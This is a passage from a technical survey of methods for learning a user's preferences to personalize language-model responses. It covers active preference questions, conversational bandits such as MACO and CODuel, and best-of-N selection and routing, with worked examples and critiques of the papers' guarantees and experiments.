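for the true θ. The variance of ηᵢ is σ′(θ·zᵢ), which is the weight that comparison i has in H. Measuring the error with H therefore adjusts for how noisy each answer is, instead of using one scale R for all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true vector always satisfies

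‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖, measured using H(θ)⁻¹, ≤ γ,

γ = √λ(S + ½) + (2/√λ) log[(2^d/δ)(1 + t/(4dλ))^(d/2)],

where d is the number of features, t the number of answers and S a known limit on the length of θ. It also assumes that no z is longer than 1.

Earlier guarantees replaced every σ′ with its smallest possible value, which made the error bound a thousand times larger for an event such as a click that happens once in a thousand views. The new set avoids this, and *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) still uses it, but it is far too large to guide a short questionnaire. For Ines's hundred comparisons, with S = 1.2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, γ is 15.7, and the set still contains every vector of length up to 1.2, so it rules out nothing. The approximate ranges from H⁻¹ already show that she likes detail.

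### Asking where the uncertainty is largest

Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair whose predicted reward gap could be furthest from the truth. If the confidence set is an ellipsoid around θ̂ shaped by H(θ̂), the largest possible error in the predicted gap is the set's radius times √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The radius is the same for all pairs, so they show the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z. For Ines, repeating the heat pump pair scores 0.46, and a pair with z = (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.52.

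PReF can also generate the two responses for a question instead of picking them from a list. Among all feature differences z of a given length, the best one points along ν, the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. PReF therefore steers a language model to write one response with features near ν/2 and another with features near −ν/2. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen for their uncertainty gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random questions. The trial with volunteers had no group that answered random questions, so it did not test whether people benefited from the rule.

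The guarantee behind the rule is much weaker than the results. Faury and colleagues' set uses H(θ), which changes with θ, so the set isn't an ellipsoid. To get an ellipsoid, Shenfeld and colleagues evaluate H at the estimate and enlarge the radius by a factor they give as e^d, which is about 400 with six features. Their proof gives a larger factor than they state, because its exponent contains γ, which grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. The radius therefore grows as a power of the number of answers, and the bound on the error may not shrink at all. They acknowledge the exponential factor and note that it does not affect which pair the rule selects.

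Limiting the estimate to length S would cap the enlargement at e^S, about 3.3 for S = 1.2. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) instead avoids an exponential factor with an initial exploration phase that shrinks the confidence set before later steps use it.

CAPE gained much less from choosing its questions. Five questions selected by information gain did as well as six random ones. The gain was probably smaller because a direct question about humour always addresses humour, whereas two random responses may hardly differ in the features for which the user's preferences are still uncertain. The benefit of choosing questions also depends on the features being fixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little reason to prefer uncertainty-based selection to random selection when the preferences are used to train the language model itself by direct preference optimisation.

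### A questionnaire fixed in advance

A developer can also work out the best mix of questions before meeting any user. This is optimal design, which Mukherjee and colleagues extend from single items to lists of responses that a person rates or ranks together. For list i, let Aᵢ be a matrix whose columns are the responses' feature vectors if people rate them, or the differences between those vectors if people rank them. The system shows list i with probability π(i), and the probabilities maximise

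log det V, where V = Σᵢ π(i)AᵢAᵢᵀ.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the same probabilities also minimise the largest uncertainty across the lists, where a list's uncertainty is the sum of aᵀV⁻¹a over the columns a of its matrix. At the optimum, this maximum equals d, the number of features. Some optimal solution uses at most d(d + 1)/2 lists, so with six features 21 lists are enough, however many the developer has to choose from.

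Random sampling can be much worse than the optimal design. Suppose there are 100 pairs, of which 99 differ by one unit of detail and one differs by one unit of formality. With random sampling, 1% of the questions are about formality, and the worst uncertainty is 100. With the optimal design, half the questions are about formality, which lowers the worst uncertainty to 2.

A fixed questionnaire cannot be adapted to a user's answers, but the developer can check every response beforehand. Because all users judge the same pairs, their choices also provide the overlap needed to learn a reward basis.

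### Pairs that teach little

A question whose answer is hard to predict may still reveal nothing about the user's preferences. Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, picks the question whose possible answers the system considers equally likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing two identical options is an optimal question under this rule, even though the answer teaches the system nothing. Nearly identical options, such as robot speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, also make a bad question.

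Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if θ were known.

Suppose again that a new user is equally likely to have Ines's tastes or Paul's. Before asking, each answer has a probability of 50% for all three of these pairs:

| Pair | z | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical responses | (0, 0) | 0 bits |
| A or B | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.11 bits |
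| Detailed and casual, or brief and formal | (1, −1) | 0.31 bits |

The last pair is also the easiest to answer. Bıyık and colleagues found that people rated questions chosen this way as easier than questions chosen by volume removal.

Larger differences do not help indefinitely. PReF's rule measures uncertainty about the reward gap, and for a fixed direction it always prefers a longer z. But an answer adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to H, so what it teaches depends on p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z. Take a pair with a predicted gap of 6, on which the user's choice is almost certain. Halving all its differences cuts zᵀH⁻¹z to a quarter, yet p(1 − p) rises from 0.0025 to 0.045, and the answer teaches 4.6 times as much. Along any one direction the best gap is about 2.4, where the user gives the expected answer 92% of the time. (This assumes that the current estimate is about right. Early on, an answer that contradicts a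 confident prediction can be very informative.)

Extreme pairs may also be unnatural. Asking a language model for one response at each end of ν can produce an exhaustive lecture and a curt slogan. Ines may reject the lecture even though she usually likes more detail. A developer can limit the search to responses the model would plausibly write, but the responses in each pair will then differ less.

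The best question also depends on what the answers are for. If the system only has to know which response in each pair the user prefers, it can ignore pairs whose winner is already clear. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) allocates comparisons by the variance of the answer, so a pair with a 90% favourite gets about a third as many as an even one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn the idea into a rule for feature vectors. They ask about the pair with the largest value of

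margin of error of θ̂·z − |θ̂·z|.

If Ines's estimated weight is 2.0 ± 1.2 on jokes and −0.41 ± 0.81 on formality, a system that chooses questions by uncertainty alone asks about jokes. A system using Zhao and Jun's rule asks about formality, because the estimate for jokes already shows that she likes them.

They prove that the saving can be large. Suppose each of d questions concerns one feature, and the user's weight is 1 on every feature except the last, where it is a small ε. Ignoring logarithms, asking each question equally often takes a number of answers proportional to d/ε², while their rule takes a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 2,000 and 120.

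Most of those 120 questions go toward finding the sign of a weight that is close to zero for this user. That makes sense for a reward model that must rank every pair correctly, but it is a poor use of one person's time. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm also asks all its questions a second time, because their confidence bound does not hold when questions depend on earlier answers. They say the 2011 theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues has the same restriction, but that theorem does hold for such questions.

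### Finding the best response to one prompt

Someone who wants a dinner idea does not need the system to know their tastes in everything. UserAlign, the method of Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, looks only for the best response in a pool written for one prompt. It repeats these steps:

1. Fit θ̂ to the user's choices so far, with its length limited to S.
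2. Collect the vectors that remain plausible.
3. Take the response that is best under θ̂ as the current favourite.
4. Find the challenger that could beat it by the most under any plausible vector.
5. If that lead is at most ε, return the favourite. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the two.

In the version with a guarantee, a vector is plausible if its log-loss (the negative log-probability of the user's choices) exceeds the best fit's by no more than a tolerance taken from *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023). With 64 features and S = 3, the tolerance after 199 answers is about 1,059, but no allowed vector can have a log-loss above 607. Every allowed vector is therefore still plausible, and this version usually ran to the limit of 199 questions.

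The practical version treats every choice as error-free, so when the user picks A over B, it discards all vectors that favour B. Suppose Ines picks A over B and then over C, the exhaustive and stiff response at (0.9, 0.9). UserAlign can stop after these two choices because A has won. It has learned little else about her, since the vector (−0.5, −1.0), which belongs to somebody who dislikes detail, also fits both choices.

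Ines makes errors, though. She picks A over B 69% of the time and A over C 56% of the time, so this procedure returns A in only 39% of cases. It returns C in 50%, because C enters late and has to win only one comparison. If a user's answers contradict each other so that no vector fits them all, UserAlign keeps only θ̂. The challenger's possible lead is then zero, so the questions end even though the contradiction shows that the user's answers are noisy. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences within a short session on one task.

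Their simulated users, played by GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, fit that assumption well. The table shows the average number of questions and how often the selected response beat the model's default one.

| Task | Pool | UserAlign, ε = 0.5 | UserAlign, ε = 0 | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 20 | 11.4 questions, 100% | 19.1 questions, 98.7% | 20 questions, 90.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 11.6 questions, 94.7% | 20.7 questions, 100% | 20 questions, 85.3% |
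| Existing benchmark | 20 | 5.0 questions, 84.8% | 21.1 questions, 96.3% | 20 questions, 81.6% |
| Images | 40 | 34.1 questions, 86.0% | 49.3 questions, 94.7% | 50 questions, 84.0% |

A user who never errs can find the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons, without any features or vectors, by comparing the winner so far with each remaining response. With ε = 0, UserAlign needs about as many questions as this method for the responses, and more than the method's 39 for the images. It saves questions when it stops early or when the pool is larger. With 1,000 meal suggestions, UserAlign reached a win rate of 97% after 20 questions, compared with 83% for random questions. Keeping the winner each time would have taken 999 comparisons.

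The researchers also recruited 960 people online. When participants followed their own tastes, the meal chosen after ten UserAlign questions beat the default 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% after ten random questions and 43.8% for a random meal from the pool. For images, the win rates after 20 questions were 82.4% with UserAlign and 79.2% with random questions. With 120 sessions per condition and standard errors of three to four points, neither gap between UserAlign and random questions is clearly more than chance. The gaps were wider, at 11 and 8.5 points, when participants played an assigned persona. Asking questions of either kind clearly helped, but part of that gain may come from familiarity, since participants had usually just seen and chosen the winning response.

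### When to stop asking

Sessions in that study averaged 7.5 minutes, or about 25 seconds per comparison, including time spent on instructions. Because comparisons take this much of a user's attention, there should be a reason to ask for more of them.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. They prove that a system which picks questions this way should stop exactly when every available question would gain less than its penalty. Suppose the system can only ask the user to choose between A and B, the user is equally likely to be like Ines or Paul, and the penalty is 0.1 bits. Asking the first time gains 0.11 bits, so the system asks. Asking again would gain 0.09 bits, so it stops.

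The penalty for asking can vary from question to question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) assigns a smaller penalty to a pair if one feature differs much more than the others, because people are expected to find such pairs easier to interpret. In four simulated robot tasks, the stopping rule came close to the best achievable total of information minus penalty. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking 25 seconds of a person's time. Bits are an awkward measure of a question's value, because some of them concern features that will never change which responses the system gives.

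UserAlign's threshold ε avoids that conversion by limiting how much reward the user could still be missing. The same test works for a vector meant for many prompts. The system takes a sample of typical prompts with several candidate responses each, draws vectors from the approximate posterior, and checks how much reward the current choices would lose under each vector. If the average loss is small, more questions would make the vector more precise without noticeably improving the responses. For Ines, the loss could be small while her weight on formality is still uncertain, if the detailed candidates are rarely formal.

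## Learning preferences while serving the user

With a questionnaire, the system can choose responses purely for the information they provide about the user's preferences. But if each response must also serve the user, the system faces a bandit problem, in which an informative response that the user dislikes adds to its regret.

### Optimism and elimination

Suppose Ines rates each response, and her ratings average out to her reward. Her true weights are 1.0 on detail and 0.6 on worked examples. The system has shown her eight fully detailed responses without any examples, so it knows that she likes detail, but its estimated weight on examples is still zero. It now has two candidates:

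| Candidate | Estimated reward | Bonus | Total | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0), no worked example | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 1), one worked example | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

Going by estimated reward alone, the system would serve the first kind of response in every round. It would lose 0.4 each time and never find out, since those responses contain no examples. An optimistic system serves the response with the highest total of estimated reward and uncertainty:

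θ̂·φ + r√(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

Here V and r are the matrix and radius of the confidence ellipsoid, with r = 0.7. The response with a worked example has a large bonus because Ines has never rated a response of that kind. Once she rates it 1.2, its estimated reward rises to 0.87, and it would be chosen even without the bonus.

If the ellipsoid contains the true vector, a response's total is never below its true reward. The served response has the highest total, so its total is at least the true reward of the best available response. Its own true reward is at most twice its bonus below that total, so the loss in that round is also at most twice the bonus. Serving a response shrinks its bonus, so the system can't keep making the same large mistake.

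Elimination works with a fixed pool of responses and repeats three steps:

1. Show the remaining responses until every estimated reward is within ε of the truth.
2. Drop each response whose estimate is more than 2ε below the leader's.
3. Halve ε.

As long as the errors stay within ε, the best response can't appear to trail by more than 2ε, so it isn't eliminated. Halving ε takes about four times as many showings, but by then only good responses remain. The method needs the same pool for many rounds. Users don't want to read the same text repeatedly, so in practice the options have to be styles or personas, which produce a new text for each prompt. Elimination is also permanent, whereas an optimistic system can return to a response it has stopped showing.

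### Questions between responses

Exploration burdens the user less if the system can ask about a key term instead of serving a doubtful response. ConUCB, an optimistic algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, occasionally asks such a question before serving an item. It chooses the key term whose answer should most reduce the error in the estimated rewards of the items currently on offer. Each item's exploration bonus accounts separately for the uncertainty left by the ratings and by the key-term answers.

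In their simulations, the timing of the questions mattered more than their number. Asking 30 questions in the first 1,000 rounds, 20 of them in the first 55, led to much lower regret than asking 100 questions spread evenly. Asking about key terms also worked better than asking for the same number of extra ratings of single items, so the gain didn't come only from more feedback. A test on news articles used real clicks, but the researchers simulated the key-term answers from each user's clicks in the previous month.

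Later algorithms have smaller bounds on regret. In the table, d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| Algorithm | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| ConUCB | d√T log T |
| ConLinUCB-BS | d√(T log T) |
| CLiSK | √(dT log T) + d |
| CLiME | √(dT log T) |

ConLinUCB, from *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits*, estimates θ from ratings and key-term answers in one step. CLiSK and CLiME, from *Leveraging the Power of Conversations*, remove a factor of √d from the regret bound, which is a factor of 16 for a 256-number embedding. The same paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below a constant times √(dT), so there is little room to improve the bound further.

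CLiSK adds random noise to the key terms' features before choosing one, so that it explores more directions. In the paper's example, a system asks about "dark comedy" instead of "comedy", but this still requires a way to turn a slightly altered vector into a question that a person can answer. CLiME asks only about directions in which it has too little feedback. It splits V into perpendicular directions, finds those whose eigenvalue is below αt, where t is the current round and α a constant, and asks about the key terms closest to them. The threshold rises every round because the questions have to continue at a steady rate. Once a system has settled on one kind of response, the ratings it receives add little information about the other directions.

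None of these bounds counts the questions themselves as a cost. A user who has to answer hundreds of them would probably disagree.

### MACO

*A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* combines elimination with key-term questions in an algorithm called MACO. One user has M devices, such as a phone and a laptop. Each device has its own pool of candidate responses, and a cloud server combines the feedback from all of them. Learning runs in phases, numbered p = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each phase:

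1. Each device averages φφᵀ over its remaining responses and splits the result into d perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of a direction measures how well the responses cover it.
2. The device sends the server every direction whose eigenvalue is below 3/(4(1 − 4^−p)d).
3. For each of these directions, the server finds the key term that points most nearly along it. It also works out how often the device should ask about that term, with more questions for smaller eigenvalues.
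4. The device asks the questions and shows all its remaining responses equally often.
5. The server fits a single θ̂ to the feedback from all devices and phases, and sends it back.
6. Each device drops the responses whose estimated reward is more than 2^(1−p)/√M below its leader's.

Suppose Ines's laptop has two responses left, (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), where the first coordinate is detail and the second is formality, with negative values meaning casual. The eigenvalues are 0.92 for detail and 0.08 for formality. Only formality falls below the phase 2 threshold of 0.4, so the laptop reports it, and the server might have the laptop ask about "textbook language". If that term points exactly along formality, the laptop asks 32 questions for every 100 responses it shows. With four devices, the laptop then drops the less promising response if the estimated gap between the two is above 0.25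 in phase 2, or above 0.125 in phase 3.

Other elimination algorithms cover neglected directions by calculating an optimal design. MACO uses questions instead. In a timing test, it ran 2.4 to 5.6 times as fast as a version that calculated the design, and earned almost the same average reward.

The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The feature vectors of all responses and key terms have length 1, and θ has length at most 1.
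- The noise in ratings and in key-term answers is 1-sub-Gaussian, so its tails are no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution.
- The same θ determines the feedback on every device.
- The key terms are rich. For every direction v of length 1, some key term has φₖ·v ≥ β, with β close to 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret over all devices is then

O(√(dMT log(AM log T/δ))).

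Here d is the number of features, M the number of devices, T the number of rounds on each device, A the number of responses in a device's pool, and δ the permitted risk of failure. O and Ω hide constant factors. Any method that asks at most one key-term question per round has an expected regret of at least Ω(√(dMT)) on some problem. This lower bound puts MACO within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. Devices that learned separately would have a combined regret of about M√(dT), so sharing should reduce regret by a factor of √M.

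The assumption about rich key terms is much stronger than it sounds. With d = 256 features and β = 0.9, covering every direction takes more than 10^90 key terms. The paper suggests that d perpendicular terms are enough, but a direction midway between all of them then has β = 1/√d = 1/16. Since the number of questions grows with 1/β², the server would have to ask 256 times as many as with β = 1. One step of the proof also leaves out cross terms that vanish only when a key term points exactly along the missing direction. One of the paper's test settings had only 13 key terms for 256 features, so at least 243 independent directions had no suitable term.

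The rule can also require many questions. A pool of 40 responses covers at most 40 of 256 directions, so at least 216 eigenvalues are zero, and a device has to ask at least 63 questions for every 100 responses it shows. This number rises toward 75 as the device drops responses from the pool, although by then its estimate of the user's preferences should be better.

The tests can't have followed the published schedule. With the paper's settings (256 features, 40 responses and four devices), that schedule's first phase alone should take about 20,000 rounds per device, yet one 5,000-round run completed six phases. The code must therefore show each response far fewer times than the guarantee requires.

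MACO still did very well in those tests. The table shows the total regret of four devices after 1,000 rounds each on StyleEval, a dataset of responses in different styles, using text embeddings from two companies.

| Method | Google embeddings | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB (optimism without questions) | 496 | 401 |
| ConLinUCB-BS | 992 | 782 |
| ConUCB | 238 | 190 |
| MACO | 39 | 55 |

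ConLinUCB-BS has a better regret bound than ConUCB, but its measured regret here was about four times ConUCB's, so the bounds are a poor guide to which method works best. MACO's bound is √(dMT log(AM log T/δ)) up to a constant factor. With 256 features, that expression comes to roughly 3,000, while the measured regret was 39.

It is unclear how much MACO gained from sharing feedback between devices. The other methods learned separately on each device, which should have put them at a disadvantage. But MACO's regret per device was 9.8 with four devices and 9.6 with sixteen, and it would have halved if it fell with the square root of the number of devices. Most of the gain over ConUCB probably came from something else, such as elimination or asking more questions.

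Each reward was the cosine similarity between a simulated user's vector and the response's features, rather than a person's rating. For vectors of length 1, this similarity equals θ·φ. The rewards therefore fit the linear model by construction, and the tests don't show how well MACO performs with the noise in human answers.

### Many users with short sessions

MACO's user returns for thousands of rounds, whereas Puech and colleagues study users who each ask 24 questions and never come back. For each question, the system shows two answers, written in two of its six teaching personas, and the user picks one. Both answers count toward regret. The system starts with no data, so later users can benefit only from choices that earlier users made while being served.

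The CODuel algorithm learns a prior from finished sessions. The prior is a mixture of normal distributions, each describing a common pattern of tastes, plus one broad distribution for users unlike any seen so far. After each session, CODuel computes how well each pattern explains each past user's choices, then refits each pattern by logistic regression, giving more weight to the users it explains well. If the broad distribution explains a session better than every existing pattern does, CODuel adds a new pattern. After n sessions, the broad distribution keeps a weight of at least 20/(20 + n), which is half after 20 sessions and about 5% after 350.

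A new user starts from this mixture. After each choice, CODuel updates its estimate of the user's vector within every pattern, and gives more weight to the patterns that predicted the choice. Then it selects the next pair of answers by minimising

expected regret now + questions left × expected regret per question after this choice.

Suppose the user is equally likely to have preferences like Ines's or Paul's, and the system must show two different personas out of three. The thorough persona has a reward of 2 for Ines and 0 for Paul, the terse one has the reverse, and a compromise has 1.2 for both.

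| Pair shown | Expected regret now | Expected regret per question afterwards | Total with 10 questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and compromise | 1.8 | 1.34 | 15.2 |
| Thorough and terse | 2.0 | 1.04 | 12.4 |

The compromise lowers regret on this question, but Ines and Paul differ more clearly on the other pair, so seeing their choice there improves the remaining ten answers.

CODuel also learns from finished sessions how to correct the suitability ratings among its features. It runs a second learner that starts every user from the same broad prior and uses no data from other users. An "evidence gate" allows CODuel to use the learned prior only if that prior has predicted users' choices better than the second learner has over at least eight finished sessions.

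TutorDuel, the benchmark for this problem, simulates students. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna reads a student's profile, a question and two answers, and picks the answer the student would prefer. It makes 16 choices per comparison, covering both orders of the answers and both ways of labelling them. The benchmark uses these choices to set the probability that the student clicks each answer, then draws the click at random. It caps the probability at 0.9, so even a student with a strong preference clicks the wrong answer at least 10% of the time.

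Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons. The simulator agreed with one of them 74% of the time and with the other 73%, and the two agreed with each other 70% of the time. The simulator is therefore about as good as a second reader at guessing what a student described in a profile wants. These results are weaker evidence about real students, especially since one of the two researchers had written the profiles.

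Each score below is the percentage of avoidable regret that a method removed compared with showing random pairs. Avoidable regret excludes the regret caused by having to show two different personas. Each test had 350 arrivals, with students and topics that the researchers had not used while designing CODuel. One group of students followed eight handwritten profiles. The Composite students each had a different combination of seven traits, and the Quirky students also had personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists.

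| Method | Eight profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| CODuel without earlier users | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each user, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Best vector for each user, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The oracle in the last row picks each user's vector after seeing all 24 questions, then answers them from the beginning with that vector. CODuel reached 54% to 57% of the oracle's score. A real learner has to spend part of the session learning the user's preferences, so it can't match the oracle. The gap to the best fixed pair is more discouraging, because just knowing a student's two favorite personas and showing them every time would remove far more regret than CODuel does.

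CODuel's advantage over the version that ignored earlier users grew as more students arrived. Its avoidable regret per student was 14% to 16% lower in the first quarter of arrivals and 27% to 31% lower in the last. CODuel also ranked first when another model, TypeSafe Jev, played the students, with scores of 59, 55 and 53.

Most of the gain came from having a prior that described how students differ, and some of the more elaborate parts contributed little. On the students used for development, looking ahead lowered regret by only 0.5% compared with minimising regret on the current question, a difference that could be chance. A single normal distribution with a learned covariance worked as well as the mixture. Without the correction to the suitability ratings, regret rose by 2% to 4%.

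Puech and colleagues did not measure whether people were more satisfied or learned more. Students may not learn best from the teaching style they prefer.

### Combining ratings with comparisons and stated priorities

A user can easily rate one response, but "how much do you like formality?" is hard to answer without something to compare it with. HyConUCB, an algorithm by Zou and colleagues, asks users to compare key terms instead, and fits one vector to these comparisons and to item ratings. It serves the item with the highest plausible rating under its current uncertainty. When it chooses a comparison, it balances asking about the pairs whose answers are most uncertain with exploring the directions that earlier comparisons have covered least.

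If the system asks questions at a constant rate, the main term of its regret bound is, up to logarithms,

d√(T/κ⋆) / √(1 + η/v̄).

Here κ⋆ and v̄ describe the curve that turns rewards into average ratings: κ⋆ is one over the curve's average slope at the best items, and v̄ is its steepest slope at any available item. η measures how much information the comparisons provide. It is zero without questions and grows with the rate of questions. If η is three times v̄, the regret bound halves. Comparisons thus reduce the bound by a constant factor, but it still grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The reduction applies only to directions that the key terms can reach.

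One experiment shows that comparisons are better than direct answers when a user likes almost everything. If her rewards are between 5 and 7, she gives a thumbs up at least 99.3% of the time under the logistic model, so her approval gives the system almost no information. But if two key terms differ by one unit of reward, she still picks the better one 73% of the time, because the high baseline cancels out. As the researchers raised this baseline, the version that asked directly about key terms lost its advantage over a system that asked no questions, while HyConUCB kept the lowest regret.

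On other simulated users, HyConUCB cut regret by more than 40% compared with ratings alone. This took 1,000 comparisons per user over 5,000 rounds, far more than a person would answer. Having comparisons seems to matter more than how they are chosen, since choosing key-term pairs at random did slightly better than HyConUCB's own rule in one of the three simulations and in a task of choosing among four language models.

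Chat services more often need the reverse arrangement, in which users compare responses and answer direct questions about key terms. Zou and colleagues extend their analysis to this case. The system first discards any response that is worse than another with high confidence. From those that remain, it shows the user the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain.

Users also state priorities without being asked. A request for "a cheap and clean hotel" names two features, with price before cleanliness. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, treat such a request as a partial ranking of the user's weights. They use the many-way Bradley–Terry rule, with weights in place of rewards, to calculate the probability that a feature comes first, then apply the same rule to the remaining features for each later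 place.

Such rankings reveal only the differences between weights. Suppose the features are detail and humour. A user with weights (2, 1) and one with weights (1, 0) both rank detail first 73% of the time. The first user prefers a response with features (0.7, 0.7) to one with features (0.9, 0.1), with rewards of 2.1 and 1.9. The second user prefers the (0.9, 0.1) response, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. A system that learns only from rankings cannot distinguish the two users, however many rankings it collects, so it will keep serving one of them the wrong response, and its regret will grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

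Cao and colleagues solve this by also using the user's overall scores for the items she receives. Their estimate minimises the squared error in predicting those scores, plus a penalty for departing from the weights inferred from the rankings. The penalty hardly restricts changes that raise or lower all the weights together, so the scores determine their overall level. This improves the regret bound of their earlier method by a factor of √(log T), or about 3.7 after a million rounds.

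Like the key-term methods, this one assumes that the same weights determine what users ask for and what they score highly, and it needs requests and scores to be on the same scale. Another version of the method tolerates misleading requests, as long as they are rare.

### When pooling users helps

Feedback from earlier users helps if they resemble the new user, but how close the resemblance must be depends on how long she stays. Huang and colleagues work this out for m users, each with n rounds, whose preference vectors vary around a common average with standard deviation τ in every direction. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

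| Rounds per user | Total regret | Factor saved by pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Well below d/(mτ²) | d√(mn) | √m |
| In between | mnτ√d | √(d/(nτ²)) |
| Well above d/τ² | dm√n | None |

Lower bounds of the same size show that no algorithm can do much better. In the top row, users have so little data that their differences hardly matter, and they do best to learn as if they were one person. In the middle row, each user loses about τ√d per round because the group's average taste no longer approximates hers closely enough. In the bottom row, each user has enough feedback to learn alone.

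With six features and 100 users, pooling stops helping after about 24 rounds if τ is 0.5 and after about 600 if τ is 0.1. These figures are rough because the proof of the upper bounds requires at least md² rounds per user, which is 3,600 here. For sessions that long, pooling helps only if τ is below about 0.04, which would make the users nearly identical.

Learning from earlier users helped CODuel in sessions of only 24 questions, even though its students differed widely. One likely reason is that it learned both the average taste and which tastes go together. Huang and colleagues' table is for users who vary equally in all directions, so the system can't use one of a person's weights to predict the others. In TutorDuel, replacing CODuel's prior with a single narrow distribution around the average raised regret by 9% to 30%. On the eight handwritten profiles, HierTS, a competing method that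 learns only the average from earlier users, scored 23, below the 30 that CODuel scored without using earlier users.

Pooling across users can do harm when their tastes are unrelated. In a simulation with random tastes, CODuel without its evidence gate had 13% more avoidable regret than a learner that treated each user separately. With the gate, the difference was within 1%.

MACO has no such check. Its tests with more devices represent platforms that group similar users, but the algorithm fits one vector to all of them. If three devices belong to people with Ines's tastes and the fourth to Paul, whose tastes are the exact opposite, the pooled vector points in the same direction as Ines's but is half as long. The server then ranks Paul's responses in reverse order, and his device permanently drops the ones he likes best.

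## Producing a tailored response from the vector

A system can use an estimate of θ to choose among finished responses, choose which language model writes the response, state the user's preferences in the prompt, adjust the text during generation, or change the model itself. Methods that act before a response exists generate fewer unused responses, but they rely on predicting how the response will turn out.

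### Picking the best of N candidates

The simplest method, best-of-N, generates N responses to the prompt x and serves

y* = the yᵢ with the highest θ·φ(x,yᵢ).

Suppose that, without tailoring, a model writes a response like A 20% of the time, one like B 70% of the time, and one like C, the exhaustive and stiff response, 10% of the time. Ines's rewards for them are 0.7, −0.1 and 0.45. She gets a response like A 20% of the time from a single draw, 59% from the best of four, and 89% from the best of ten. The computation required grows in proportion to N, the number of candidates, while the benefit levels off. If the candidates' rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is only 2.5 above it.

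The user gets these gains in full only if the scores are right. If the estimated rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with her true rewards, she gets about half the gain, however many candidates the system generates.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how much the quality of the chosen response depends on the scores used to choose it. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 64 candidates for each task, such as a headline in a particular user's style, and the researchers graded each candidate by its word overlap with the text the user had actually written. When they used this grade to choose the winner, results kept improving up to 64 candidates. The best of four general-purpose reward models achieved at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets, even though its input included the user's profile. The improvement measured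 with the word-overlap grade somewhat overstates what is achievable, because some candidates share words with the user's text by luck, which no selector could predict.

Scoring can also take a lot of compute, and with an 8-billion-parameter reward model it took about as much as generating the candidates. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a ranker with a few million parameters that reuses the generator's internal representations. The ranker beat the general-purpose reward models on every dataset. A linear reward needs similarly little compute if a script can calculate the features, but much more if a second language model has to grade every candidate.

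### Routing and prompting in the Arena study

Routing applies the same rule to responses from different models. To avoid generating them all, a router can predict θ·φ for each model from the prompt and send the prompt to the model with the highest prediction. A router can also use explicit instructions from the user, such as "cheaper". In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a language model first removes the models that don't fit the user's instruction, and a bandit algorithm chooses among the rest.

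Fradkin and colleagues compared routing with stating the user's tastes in the prompt. They began by fitting a choice model to 115,396 Arena votes, in which a user's reward for a response is

reward = style weights·style features + attribute weights·model attributes + model constant − β·L(s).

The attributes are the model's benchmark score, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons at length before answering. The constant accounts for whatever else makes a model popular. The accuracy grade s runs from 0 to 10, L(s) is the reward an average user loses compared with a perfect grade, and β is the user's weight on accuracy, which averages 1 across users. Voters choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with "both are bad" as a third option whose reward depends on the prompt. A small term accounts for the response's position on the screen.

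The fit estimates how weights vary across the population, not the weights of any one voter. A feature that half the users love and half hate hardly moves the average vote, but it makes votes between responses that differ in it harder to predict from their other features. The fit can infer the spread of tastes from such patterns. These are the style features on which users differ most:

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across users |
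|---|---|---|
| Has a link | −0.06 | 1.5 |
| Has emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Has a table | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Assertive hedging | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Tentative hedging | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Length is the only one of these on which most users agree. Just 9% prefer shorter responses, with everything else equal.

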